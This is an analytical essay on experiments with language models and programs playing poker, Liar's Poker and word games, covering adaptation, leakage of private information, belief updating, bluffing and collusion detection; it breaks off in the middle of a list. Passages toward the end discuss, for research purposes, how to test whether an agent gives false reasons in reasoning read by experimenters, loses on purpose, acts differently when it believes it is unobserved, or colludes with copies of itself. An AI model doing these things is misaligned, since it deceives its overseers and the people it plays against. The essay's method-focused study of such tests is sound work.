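Models can't adapt during GTO Wizard's test. They can in Game Arena, but it doesn't report whether they did. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) studied adaptation more directly in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, using 100-hand matches of two-player Leduc poker. The players were programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the code shows how they adapt. The results are only weak evidence of how Gemini itself would play.

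The procedure builds a collection of programs over 20 rounds. In each round, Gemini receives descriptions of the earlier programs and writes a new one to beat the current mixture of them. In the strongest version, the search system AlphaEvolve has the language model modify many candidate programs and keeps developing those that score well. The researchers then tested the final mixture against three fixed opponents from outside the collection.

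| Player | Against equilibrium play | Against a player who always calls | Against a player who always folds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs from AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | +110.3 | +42.0 | +49.3 |
| Programs from a single attempt per round | −19.6 | +99.7 | +41.0 | +40.4 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | +62.1 | +57.4 | +39.8 |

The AlphaEvolve programs win more on average than the equilibrium strategy, but only because they win more against the player who always calls. They do worse than the equilibrium strategy against the other two opponents. If those two are equally common, the player who always calls must make up at least 17% of the field for the programs to have the higher average.

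The most profitable single program counts how often its opponent folds, calls and raises in each situation. From these counts it estimates *f*, the chance that the opponent will fold to a raise, and calculates:

value of a raise = f × pot + (1 − f) × average result if the opponent calls

*f* falls towards zero against a player who always calls, so the program stops bluffing and raises only with strong cards. *f* rises towards 1 against a player who always folds, and the program should then raise with any card. The AlphaEvolve mixture as a whole seems to exploit constant folding poorly. If the returns are in chips and each player antes one, as in standard Leduc poker, a player who raised every time would win 100 chips per match from the constant folder, whereas the mixture won 42.

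Hennes and colleagues also ran the procedure on rock-paper-scissors, where the contribution of the varied collection is clearer. Each program played matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs from past competitions. When Gemini wrote programs in a single attempt without information about earlier ones, the result won by 135 points on average but lost to its toughest opponent by 614. When Gemini was given descriptions of the earlier programs, the average was about the same, at 130, but the worst loss was only 67. Preparing for varied opponents therefore prevented heavy losses but did not raise the average margin.

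The Leduc opponents never change their play, so they test only whether a program can find a fixed habit. An opponent that changed its play could fold often for 30 hands to invite bluffs and then start calling. A program that averages over the whole match would be slow to detect the change.

### What two-player tables can't test

With only two players, a model has no reason to go easy on a copy of itself, so two-player experiments can't test whether it would do so if a third player lost chips as a result.

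An agent with one opponent also never has to decide whom to play against. At a larger table, it might avoid a strong player's bets and enter more pots with a weak one, which requires it to remember each player's habits separately. It must also allow for players who have yet to act. Against one opponent, GPT-5.2 profited from playing 96% of its hands, but with five opponents, somebody is much more likely to hold a strong hand, and playing that many would probably lose money.

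## Experiments with three or more players

In games with three or more players, an agent's result depends on which opponents it faces and on how those opponents play against one another. Researchers can seat one agent with a fixed group, seat it with several copies of a single opponent, or keep changing the line-up. The best-known multiplayer experiment, from 2019, used the first two arrangements.

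### Pluribus among professionals, and the reverse

The six-player program Pluribus calculated a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself for eight days. During a hand, it refines that strategy by searching a few moves ahead. The search allows each player to continue with the rough strategy or with a version that favors folding, calling or raising (Facebook AI, 2019). Pluribus must therefore choose moves that do reasonably well even if opponents change their play later in the hand.

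In the first design, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days with five professionals at a time. The 13 professionals who took part shared $50,000 based on their results, so each had a reason to win chips from the others as well as from Pluribus. Every player began each hand with 100 big blinds. After correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

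The second design reversed the seats. Three professionals each played 5,000 hands with five copies of Pluribus.

| Professional | Result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | −4.0 | 2.2 |
| Chris Ferguson | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| Linus Loeliger | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average | −2.3 | about 1.0 |

No individual loss reaches two standard errors, but the average result is 2.2 standard errors below zero, so the evidence is stronger for the three professionals as a group than for any one of them. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Ferguson received an extra $2,000 for outperforming Elias. Their results differ by 1.5 bb/100, with a standard error of about 3, so luck could easily have decided who won that prize.

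The second design would be unfair if the copies helped one another. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that Pluribus doesn't adapt its strategy to its opponents, so a copy can't recognise another copy and favour it. During training, each copy changed its strategy only to increase its own winnings.

The copies may still have had a subtler advantage, because each had trained against opponents that play exactly as the other four copies do. In three-player Kuhn poker, a player can lose chips simply because its equilibrium strategy doesn't match the others', even without collusion. Part of the professionals' loss might reflect such a mismatch. But in the first design Pluribus was the only AI at the table and still won, so the two designs together are more convincing than either alone.

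### Seven language models at one table

In Poker Arena (June 2026), Singla and colleagues seated the same seven language models together for 50 sessions of 20 hands.

| Model | Chips won or lost | 95% interval | First places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +15,730 | +6,720 to +26,351 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | +3,705 | −2,623 to +9,957 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −937 | −6,141 to +4,398 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1,060 | −7,730 to +5,945 | 9 |
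| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2,095 | −7,240 to +3,205 | 4 |
| Qwen3-max | −2,785 | −8,028 to +2,701 | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | −12,558 | −18,206 to −6,693 | 3 |

Only the intervals for Claude and Kimi exclude zero, and the four models in the middle are statistically tied. (One table in the paper gives Kimi's lower limit as −127,206, but a model can lose at most 50,000 chips in 50 sessions.) Even Claude's lead over Grok is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about −600 to +24,700 chips based on the published results for each session.

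Because the blinds rise tenfold during a session, the last few hands have a large effect on the totals. Winning ten big blinds adds 100 chips in the first five hands and 1,000 in the last five. Claude won 3,475 chips in its best session, a result that depended heavily on the 17th hand, when it re-raised Grok with ace-queen. Grok folded, but GPT-5.4 went all-in. Claude won even though the shared cards included no ace or queen. This pot appears to have earned Claude about 1,500 chips, nearly a tenth of its total for the tournament. Singla and colleagues don't report using duplicate dealing or AIVAT, so this kind of luck still affects the ranking.

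Kimi accounted for 65% of the losing models' combined losses. In the seven sessions where Kimi lost at least 900 of its 1,000 chips, Claude won 7,315 chips, almost half of its total. Much of Claude's success may therefore have come from one weak opponent, though the session results don't show whose chips it won. Because the line-up never changed, the experiment can't show how Claude would do without Kimi. The paper also doesn't report whether the seating order varied, which could matter because a player who acts just after a weak opponent has an advantage.

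Claude won 16,340 chips in sessions 11 to 40, then lost chips in nine of the last ten sessions. This change could be chance, but Singla and colleagues note that model versions drifted during the 27-day experiment. "Claude Opus 4.6" may therefore refer to slightly different models in different sessions.

### Two of the nine behavioural scores

Singla and colleagues also score each model from 0 to 1 on nine aspects of its play, including bluffing, composure and awareness of position. Grok has the highest mean, 0.614, while Claude, which led in chips, is fifth at 0.575. They conclude that a ranking by chips hides differences in ability. But the 95% intervals for the two means overlap (0.528 to 0.701 for Grok and 0.485 to 0.663 for Claude), so the order of the means is also uncertain. Singla and colleagues attribute Claude's chip lead to even scores with no serious weakness, but three of the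 other six models had more even scores, so this explanation is weak.

The mean is useful only if each score measures what its name suggests. The **bluffing score** is:

0.40 × success + 0.25 × intent + 0.20 × board + 0.15 × (0.5 × weak calls / bluffs)

A bluff here means any bet or raise after the flop with equity below 35%. The terms are:

- *Success* is the share of bluffs that make every opponent fold immediately.
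- *Intent* is the share in which the model's reasoning shows, according to another language model, that it knew its hand was weak.
- *Board* is the share made when the shared cards suit a bluff.
- *Weak calls / bluffs* compares the share of calls made with equity below 35% with the share of bets and raises that are bluffs. Half of this ratio counts, up to a maximum of 1.

Grok has the highest bluffing score, 0.83, but the score is based on only six bluffs, four of which worked. Singla and colleagues require 20 for full confidence. Five of the six bluffs came on boards classed as suitable, but a board qualifies if it contains an ace, king or queen, a pair, or three cards of one suit, or if no card is higher than a nine. About 83% of flops qualify, so a model that bluffed at random would bluff on suitable boards about as often as Grok did.

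The score also doesn't show whether a model bluffs often enough. A model that bluffed once in 1,000 hands could score a perfect 1 if that bluff succeeded on a suitable board and a few of its calls were weak. When several players are still in, the 35% rule can also count a bet with a better-than-average hand as a bluff, because the average equity with four players is only 25%.

The paper's example of a Grok bluff is doubtful. Grok had an ace and an eight, made no pair, and bet on the flop and the turn. DeepSeek called the first bet with a king and a jack but folded to the second. Grok described its hand as weak in its reasoning, but it was ahead. Only six of the 44 remaining cards would have given DeepSeek the better hand on the river, so Grok's equity on the turn was 86%. If the software calculates equity from the players' actual cards, the turn bet wasn't a bluff under the 35% rule. If the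 software counted both bets as bluffs, the flop bet counted as a failure because DeepSeek called, even though it was part of a plan that won the pot.

The **strategic mixing score** is meant to show whether a model varies its actions unpredictably. It groups decisions by betting round and position. For each group, it calculates:

mixing = 1 − (uses of the most common action / all decisions in the group)

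The final score is the average over the groups. The groups don't account for the model's cards, which matters even in two-player Kuhn poker. A first player who always bets the jack and king and always checks the queen bets two-thirds of the time, so its opening bets have a mixing score of 1/3 even though it never chooses randomly. A perfect first player can always check at the start and score 0. A high score may therefore come from variety in the cards a model receives, even if it plays each card predictably.

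### Whether memory helped

Because the main sessions reportedly began with empty notebooks, Claude's lead can't be evidence that memory across sessions helps. The separate experiment tests this directly by comparing play with and without notes, over ten sessions of ten hands in each condition. The table gives average chips per session, with intervals calculated from the published session results.

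| Model | Condition A | Condition B | Swing (A − B) | 95% interval for the swing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | +114.6 | −36 to +266 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | −109.4 | −244 to +25 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | −93 to +8 | 0.09 |

Singla and colleagues conclude that memory helps some models and hurts others, but none of the three models' results changed by a statistically significant amount, and a single session accounts for nearly half of Kimi's change. Comparing the changes between models is a better test of their claim. GPT's and Kimi's changes differ by 224 chips per session, with a p-value of about 0.05. But these two changes are the most extreme of the three, and choosing them after seeing the results makes a large difference more likely to appear by chance.

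Even a clear difference wouldn't show which model benefited, because the paper is inconsistent about which condition had the notes. The signs in the table are based on A having the notes, and they would all reverse if B had them.

Claude's results in condition A are also strange. It lost between 35 and 80 chips in each of the ten sessions, roughly what it would lose from the blinds alone if they rose as in the main tournament. Claude may have folded almost every hand, in which case these sessions show little about how it uses notes.

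It is also unclear who else was playing. The three models' results don't add up to zero, so either they played at separate tables or other players joined them. If GPT and Kimi shared a table, some of GPT's gain could be Kimi's loss, and a change in one model's play would look like an effect of memory on both. A larger experiment should therefore give notes to one model at a time. With about 30 paired sessions, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a swing as large as GPT's, if that swing is real.

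### What changes when the opponents change

*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (February 2026) varies the opponents more deliberately. Its main agent is a small language model trained on expert hands and then with reinforcement learning, guided by a second model that estimates the long-run value of each action. It played at six-player tables against other specialised agents and three general language models from 2024.

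Over 10,000 hands, the trained agent won 15.8 bb/100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 6.8 and GPT-4o lost 8.2. The paper reports no margins of error. Without a correction for luck, the margin over 10,000 hands would normally be about ±20 bb/100, so the order of the agents is uncertain. The researchers also tested the trained agent against five sets of opponents. In the table, "PPO" is an agent trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method, "CFR" is an agent based on counterfactual regret minimisation, and "imitation" is a language model trained only on expert play.

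| Five opponents | Trained agent's result (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| 5 PPO | +18.6 |
| 3 PPO, 2 imitation | +16.2 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 2 PPO, 2 imitation | +14.1 |
| 3 PPO, 2 CFR | +12.4 |
| 5 copies of the trained agent | +1.5 |

Six identical agents should each break even on average, so the +1.5 in the last row is probably luck and gives a rough idea of the error. The second and third rows differ only in that GPT-4o replaces one PPO agent. GPT-4o did far worse than PPO in the main results, yet the trained agent won 2.1 bb/100 less with GPT-4o at the table. That difference could also be luck, but if it is real, some players profit more than others from a weak opponent.

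The paper also lists GPT-4o's exploitability as 12.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but GPT-4o lost 82 thousandths per hand in the main results. The exploitability figure therefore can't be the most that GPT-4o could lose at a six-player table.

*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) had the same six language models play each other for 5,000 hands, divided between ten tables. Gemini 3 Flash won 31.8 bb/100 (±42.4 between tables), Grok 4.1 Fast won 27.9 (±53.5) and GPT-5 mini won 22.2 (±71.3). This order means little because the results varied so much between tables.

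A comparison with Game Arena is more informative, because GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 bb/100 in its two-player matches and finished last. If ±71.3 is the standard deviation between tables, GPT-5 mini's 95% interval at six seats runs from about −29 to +73, far above its two-player result. Its six-seat opponents may have been weaker, or it may lose fewer chips per mistake at a larger table. Its heavy losses against single opponents did not predict its results against five.

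*Beyond Reasoning* reports a preliminary three-player test of Liar's Poker in which one copy of OpenAI's o3 won 15 points per 100 rounds while another copy at the same table lost 12.

### Replacing one model at a time

Vals AI came closer to separating a model's performance from that of its neighbours. By December 2025, its benchmark had covered 17 models and 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. Ten of the models first played 100 games of 100 hands, with each of ten sets of cards played in ten random seatings. Later models each played at least 50 games against changing opponents.

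For 20% of the sets of cards, Vals AI reused cards from earlier games and let new models take the places of existing ones. If only one model changes, its effect is easy to define:

effect of replacing Y with X = X's result − Y's result, with the same cards and the same nine opponents

If models X and Y play the same deals against the same opponents, neither the deal nor the choice of opponents can explain a difference in their results, although the opponents may react differently to X than to Y. The same games would also show how X affects the other players. For example, if a third model wins more whenever X replaces Y, part of that model's success depends on having X at the table. Vals AI doesn't publish these comparisons, only ratings that combine all the games.

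The ratings use TrueSkill, which estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate from the order in which players finish. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating, 1,132, compared with 1,090 for DeepSeek V3.2 (Thinking). With TrueSkill's usual settings, and ignoring uncertainty in the ratings, that gap means GPT-5.2 would finish ahead of DeepSeek in about 57% of games. GPT-5.2 also came first in Game Arena's two-player matches, so its strength doesn't seem to depend on one format or one group of opponents.

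Gemini 3 Flash, which came sixth of ten in Game Arena, ranked third in the Vals AI benchmark. Vals AI describes its style as tight (it enters few hands) and low in aggression. This style suits larger tables better, because a player who folds every hand loses 75 bb/100 with two players but only 15 with ten. Gemini 3 Flash's first place in *Interactive Benchmarks* fits this explanation. Llama 4 Maverick did badly by entering many hands, rarely betting and often folding after putting chips in.

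The other players at the table are much easier to control in Husky Hold'em Bench, where the models write programs that play for them. These programs need little computing power and don't change between games, so researchers could test each one in every possible line-up. Kumar and colleagues gave each model five stages to improve its program. Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The leading models' programs generally played a balanced or aggressive style, while lower-ranked models' programs were more defensive.

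Playing more hands measures a program's performance more precisely, but it doesn't show how well the same model would do if it wrote another program. Kumar and colleagues average their results over several trials for this reason. The number of programs each model writes matters more for comparing models than the number of hands those programs play.

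## Evidence on how agents use and reveal private information

Chip results don't show whether an agent understood its opponents' bets or revealed what cards it held. An experimenter can investigate both by replaying one decision many times and changing a single piece of information.

### Three tests for one decision

In the example hand, the third heart has just been dealt on the river. Agent 6 holds the queen and jack of hearts, and Agent 4 holds the ace of spades and the king of diamonds.

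In the **own-card test**, the experimenter changes only the cards of the agent that has to act. For example, the experimenter could replace the cards that give Agent 6 a flush with a worthless ten and nine of spades, keeping the shared cards and earlier bets the same. Agent 6 is using its cards if it bets 30 with the flush but checks with the ten-nine, and ignoring them if it acts the same way whatever it holds.

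In the **public-record test**, the experimenter changes only what everyone can see and measures both the agent's beliefs and its action. Changing the history of earlier hands is cleaner than changing the size of Agent 6's bet, because a larger bet also worsens the pot odds, and Agent 4 might then fold more often without changing its view of Agent 6. Agent 4 has to pay 30 chips for a pot of 119, so it needs to win 25.2% of the time. It should probably fold if one of Agent 6's last ten river bets was a bluff, and it should call if eight were. The experimenter also asks a separate copy of Agent 4 how likely a bluff is. If the answer rises from 10% to 80% but the agent still folds, it has understood the record but failed to act on it.

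In the **hidden-card test**, the experimenter changes only an opponent's cards. For example, the server gives Agent 6 the ten and nine of spades but must make it repeat its earlier actions, because with other cards it might bet differently, and Agent 4 could legitimately respond to that. Agent 4's prompt should then be identical, character for character, and any difference means the environment leaks. If Agent 4 can also request data from the server, the experimenter has to compare its actions over many runs. If Agent 4 called a bet in 60 of 100 runs with Agent 6's original cards and 40 of 100 with the new ones, the difference would be 2.9 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a leak.

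### How much an action reveals

An agent that passes the own-card test necessarily gives something away, since its actions depend on its cards. Leakage measures how much. It is the mutual information between the agent's cards *C* and its public action *A*, or the average amount by which seeing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the cards:

leakage = H(C) − H(C | A)

*H* is the entropy in bits, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible cards. In two-player Kuhn poker, the first player is equally likely to hold a jack, a queen or a king, so an observer who holds no card starts with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty. The table shows what that observer should believe after the first action, for the two extreme equilibrium strategies.

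| Bluffing rate α | First action | How often | Jack | Queen | King | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Check | Always | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.585 |
| 1/3 | Check | 5/9 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0 | 0.971 |
| 1/3 | Bet | 4/9 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.811 |

With α = 0, the player always checks and reveals nothing. With α = 1/3, the average uncertainty left after the action is 5/9 × 0.971 + 4/9 × 0.811 = 0.900 bits, so the action reveals 0.685 bits, or 43% of the total. Both strategies are equilibria with the same value, −1/18 of a chip per hand, so revealing information is not necessarily a mistake.

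The second player can even learn the first player's card exactly and gain nothing. If α = 1/3 and the second player holds the jack, the first player has either the queen, with which it always checks, or the king, with which it always bets. A check therefore tells the second player that it faces the queen. But the first player calls a bet with the queen two-thirds of the time, so bluffing loses 1 chip on average, the same as giving up.

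*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues) describes a balanced strategy as one that leaves an opponent unable to correlate a player's actions with its cards. But in Kuhn poker, a player can play well even when its actions correlate strongly with its cards, as long as the opponent can't profit from the correlation. An agent that folds every hand has zero leakage but plays terribly. Leakage is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how much the agent loses by revealing information.

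Small samples also make leakage look larger than it is. Even if an agent ignores its cards, some hands will coincide with some actions by chance. With *k* types of hand, *a* actions and *n* decisions, this adds roughly (*k* − 1)(*a* − 1)/(2*n* ln 2) bits to the estimate. For the 169 types of starting hand in hold'em, three actions and 1,000 decisions, the bias is about 0.24 bits. Researchers can estimate it by shuffling the cards among the logged decisions and repeating the calculation.

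### A revealing bidder in Liar's Poker

*Beyond Reasoning*, the Liar's Poker study of November 2025, describes a case in which leakage may have led to a large loss for an agent. In the three-player version, each player receives three private digits from 1 to 3. A bid such as "four 2s" is a claim that the nine digits include at least four 2s. The next player must challenge it or bid higher. When both opponents challenge, the bidder can let the bid stand or raise it once. The bidder then wins one unit from each opponent if the claim is true and loses one to each if it is false.

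The researchers seated two copies of OpenAI's o3 with Solly, a program they had trained through self-play. One o3 won 15 points per 100 rounds, Solly lost 3, and the other o3 lost 12. The winning o3 acted just after the other o3 and just before Solly.

The proposed explanation is that o3 bids according to its expected count of each digit, rarely bluffs, and assumes that others don't bluff either. Suppose the first o3 holds three 2s and bids accordingly. The next player has one 2 and would normally expect two more among the other six digits, or three in total. If it infers the first player's hand from the bid, it expects five. That inference is correct when the bidder is another o3, and the player who acts next is the first to benefit from it.

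The study calls this a subtle form of collusion between the models, but the scores don't fit that description well, because together the two o3s won only 3 points per 100 rounds from Solly. If the explanation is right, the revealing bids mostly moved points from one o3 to the other.

The researchers call these multiplayer tests preliminary and exploratory, and don't report the number of rounds or a margin of error. Solly's three-player match against humans had a standard error of 15 points after 100 hands. If the o3 games varied as much, all three results would be consistent with zero after 100 rounds, but the winning o3's result would be about three standard errors above zero after 1,000. Seat order could also affect the results for reasons unrelated to leakage. A better test would rotate the seats, calculate the leakage of each o3's bids, and replace the revealing o3 with a player that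 bluffs.

### What models believe about opponents' cards

An agent can benefit from an opponent's revealing bet only if it forms the right belief and then acts on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied these steps separately in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. One of the games was a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.

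Researchers measured a language model's beliefs about an opponent's card in two ways. They asked the model directly, and they trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the card from the language model's internal activity just before it acts. The probe was more accurate than the model's answers, so a wrong answer about an opponent's cards is weak evidence that the model has no useful information about them.

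A probe shows what a researcher can extract from an agent's internal activity, which may be more than the agent uses. It should not predict an opponent's card better than an ideal reasoner who knows the agent's card, the public record and the opponent's strategy. If it reliably does, that suggests the environment is leaking information about the opponent's card.

Sobotka and colleagues next compared the models' changes in belief with the changes Bayes' rule requires. In ordinary Kuhn poker, for example, a second player who holds the queen and sees a bet should triple the odds that the opponent holds the king rather than the jack. By the third turn of the larger game, the correlation between the models' internal updates and the correct ones had fallen by more than half. The models also tended to update too little as the hand went on.

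In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B about its opponent's hand in two-player poker and collected 1,084 answers. The model gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the reference calculation. Its updates were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones. This seems to contradict the other study's finding that models update too little, but the decline in that study was clearest in internal beliefs, whereas Ilanyan and Jain measured stated ones. Both results suggest that the models respond poorly to the strength of the evidence. Any reference calculation that takes betting into account depends on assumptions about how the opponent plays each hand.

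Better beliefs may not lead to better play. Sobotka and colleagues shifted gpt-oss's internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with the opponent holding a stronger card. If the model used that belief, its play should have become more like its play against an opponent who really held such a card. This happened only about half of the time, no more often than chance.

The clearest evidence of unused information comes from their two-player games with two actions. In about 95% of these games, the best response to the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy would have earned more than the model's own play. This was partly due to a bias toward the letter A. The models often chose the better action with a probability above 90% when it was labelled "A", but were much less reliable when it was labelled "B". Poker actions have names instead of letters, so this bias may not carry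 over to poker. GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap in these games, but the gap reappeared when the researchers added a third action.

### How often models bluff

*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) defines a bluff as betting with weak cards to deliberately misrepresent one's hand. Singla and colleagues point out that an action log doesn't show whether a player bluffed deliberately or misjudged its hand. Their bluffing score rules out some accidents by taking the player's reasoning into account, but a player can know its hand is weak without expecting a better hand to fold.

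Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, tried to identify the purpose of bluffs more precisely. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 20 sessions of hold'em, nearly all 100 hands long. In half of the sessions the agents could keep notes between hands, and in half they received strategy advice. The table separates simple bluffs from bluffs an agent made because it expected that particular opponent to fold.

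| Notes | Strategy advice | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with an opponent-based bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 19.8% | 0% |

Lin and Hou conclude that agents need memory to model their opponents. But they looked for those models in saved notes, which they allowed only some agents to keep. The complete absence of opponent models in agents without notes is therefore due in large part to the method. Those agents might have formed the same expectations during a hand without writing them down. Notes had no consistent effect on the rate of simple bluffing. Agents with notes bluffed more than agents without them when both had advice, and less when neither did.

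The notes were also unreliable. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4% had the direction right, which is not significantly better than guessing, though stronger descriptions tended to be of opponents whose play differed more from the average. One agent noted that an opponent, Doyle, folded to aggression on the turn, then raised with a nine and a six on three betting rounds until Doyle folded. A bluff like this can follow logically from a note and succeed even if the note is wrong.

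There is better evidence that notes affected play before the flop. Agents with advice and notes followed a cautious standard strategy in 67% of decisions, compared with 79% for those with advice alone. It is unclear whether this helped, because either all three agents at a table had notes or none did, so one agent's gain was another's loss.

A bluffing rate alone doesn't show whether an agent bluffs too much, because the right proportion of bluffs on the river depends on the size of the bet. When Agent 6 bets 30 into a pot of 59, an opponent who can beat only a bluff does equally well by calling or folding if 25.2% of such bets are bluffs. For a bet of 59, the share would be one-third. The percentages in the table above don't account for bet size.

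In *Cattle Trade*, a benchmark based on a card game with auctions and secret offers, pure bluffing strategies did poorly in 33 games among six models. This suggests that more deception is not necessarily a better strategy, but weaker models may have bluffed more.

### Secrets in table talk

At a table with chat, agents can also reveal their cards in their messages. The best evidence on how well models keep a secret comes from The Chameleon, a word game. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had four models play it together. All four see the same list of 16 words, but only three know which one is the secret word. The fourth, the chameleon, has to pretend to know it. Each player gives a one-word clue, then all vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if it escapes the vote or guesses the secret word afterwards.

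With GPT-5 in every seat, the informed players identified the chameleon in 64 of 100 games, but they won none because the chameleon then guessed the word every time. They could have won 23% of games by giving uninformative clues and always accusing the first player. That player is the chameleon in a quarter of games and, with uninformative clues, would guess the word one time in 16.

The clues revealed far more than they needed to. With GPT-4.1, the first informed player's clue alone let the chameleon guess the word about 85% of the time, and all the clues together about 95%. By the same leakage measure, the secret word carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and a clue must reveal at least 2.8 of them for a guesser to reach 85% accuracy.

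Telling models to be cryptic helped little. For Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced the chameleon's success at guessing from 86% to 68%, but the informed players also became worse at recognising one another, so their win rate rose only from 6% to 7%. Altering the model's internal activity to make its clues vaguer raised their win rate to 11%.

These figures probably overstate the risk in poker, because Chameleon players have to hint at the secret to prove they know it, while a poker player can say nothing or lie. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a two-player Kuhn poker task with optional table talk, which is closer to what researchers need. They could compare how well an observer guesses the cards from the bets alone and from the bets and messages together. Response times might also reveal information about a hand, so the experimenter should hide them from the observer.

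Talk can also change how opponents respond to a bluff. In an unfinished write-up on Coup, a card game in which players lie about hidden roles, Imran reports that models' bluffs were 7.4% more likely to go unchallenged when public discussion was turned off. The models did not bluff less often without discussion, so Imran tentatively suggests that discussion affects how well they judge risk.

### What written reasoning can prove

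A bluff is meant to mislead an opponent, and the rules of poker allow it. Frequent bluffing is not evidence that an agent deceives the experimenter, for example by giving a false reason for an action in the reasoning that researchers read, or by losing on purpose while claiming to try to win. ggbot's *Poker Arena*, a live table unrelated to Singla and colleagues' environment, instructs its bots to lie in public chat, for instance by claiming an unbeatable hand when they have nothing, so a bot that does this is following its prompt. The same prompt asks for private reasoning in a separate field and says that only spectators will see it, so the bot is still writing for an audience there.

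A mismatch between reasoning and action doesn't prove dishonesty. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* describes how Qwen2.5-3B correctly judged a ten and a three to be a weak hand, wrote that folding was best, and then raised. A more likely explanation is that this small model failed to act on its conclusion. Average scores for consistency between reasoning and action ranged from 1.53 to 1.88 out of 2 across five models. A score of 1.85 could mean that 15% of the samples were partly inconsistent, or that half as many were completely contradictory. The study scored only 20 samples per model, and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was one of the five models tested.

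A model's written reasoning is good evidence where researchers can check it against the facts, such as when the model misreads its hand or miscalculates the pot odds. GPT-4o, for example, called a king and a ten weak when the hand had about 60% equity. If a model repeatedly named an opponent's hidden cards confidently and correctly, that would be strong evidence that the cards had leaked.

A summary of a model's reasoning is much weaker evidence that something did not influence a decision than that it did, because a summary can leave things out. In one part of the Liar's Poker study, language models played against Solly and were also shown how Solly would play their current hand. A model could in principle have used this advice to predict Solly's own bids. The researchers considered the risk minimal because they found no sign of this in summaries of the models' reasoning and the models didn't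 know who their opponent was, among other reasons. Giving the models advice from a different program of similar strength would be a more direct check.

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's reasons for each action separately from its stated beliefs about opponents, and tracks those beliefs over time. Researchers can then check whether the beliefs respond to the public record and whether the actions fit the beliefs, although the reasons and beliefs are both still the agent's own reports.

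An experimenter has to change a stated belief to find out whether it affects an action. Suppose Agent 4 writes that Agent 6 probably has a flush and then folds. The experimenter can replace that sentence with one saying that Agent 6 is probably bluffing, and let the model continue. If it still folds every time, the stated belief probably didn't determine the action. Sobotka and colleagues similarly put the probe's estimates into the prompt. The models' actions changed considerably, but their results did not consistently improve. Text can therefore influence a decision, but this doesn't show that a model's own explanation was the reason for it.

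To test whether an agent deceives the experimenter, researchers could replay the same decisions, telling the agent in half of the runs that they will read its reasoning and in the other half that nobody will. If the agent made the same bets but gave different reasons, at least one set of explanations would be unreliable. Matching explanations could mean that the agent was honest or that it didn't believe its reasoning was private.

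## Evidence on coordination and collusion

Suppose six agents play a session of hold'em, and Agent A folds to 14 of Agent B's 20 river bets but to only 50 of the 100 river bets from the other four players. This pattern could mean that A is letting B win, but it could also have causes that don't involve coordination.

### Four causes of play that looks coordinated

A and B may be following an **agreement** that they made through messages or that a shared owner wrote into their prompts. The pattern can then appear in the first hand they play together, and it should stop when the experimenter closes the message channel or removes the plan from the prompts.

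**Tacit cooperation.** A and B may have learned over many hands that they both do better when they go easy on each other, like the players who exchange favours in three-player Kuhn poker. If so, the pattern should grow during a session and disappear when the experimenter clears the agents' notes and gives everyone new aliases.

**Copies of one model.** If A and B run on the same model, B may bet in the way A itself would bet with a strong hand, so A finds B's bets convincing. A would then fold just as often if the same bets appeared under another player's name. (A copy that recognises its own model's name and goes easy on it is a different case, because its play does depend on who the opponent is.)

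The gap between 70% and 50% could be due to chance, since it is only 1.75 standard errors here. A table of six has 30 ways to pair a player who folds with a player who bets, so luck alone should produce about one gap of this size. If luck did produce this gap, it should disappear in a fresh set of hands. With ten times as many bets and the same percentages, the gap would be 5.5 standard errors, and luck would be a very poor explanation.

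Agent A may also fold to agent B because B rarely bluffs, in which case folding saves A chips and is ordinary good play. To distinguish this from collusion, the experimenter needs to know who gains from the folds as well as how many there are.

### Tracing who gains from each action

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, built a detector that needs no list of suspicious plays. It estimates how each player's actions change everyone's expected winnings, then looks for pairs whose actions favour each other:

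1. Before and after every action, a program estimates each player's final result in the hand. It knows all the cards and assumes that everyone will play the rest of the hand with one fixed strategy.
2. The change in these estimates is the effect of the action. Suppose the estimates are +5 for A, −2 for B and −3 for C before B raises, and +9, −4 and −5 afterwards. The raise is then worth +4 to A, −2 to B and −2 to C.
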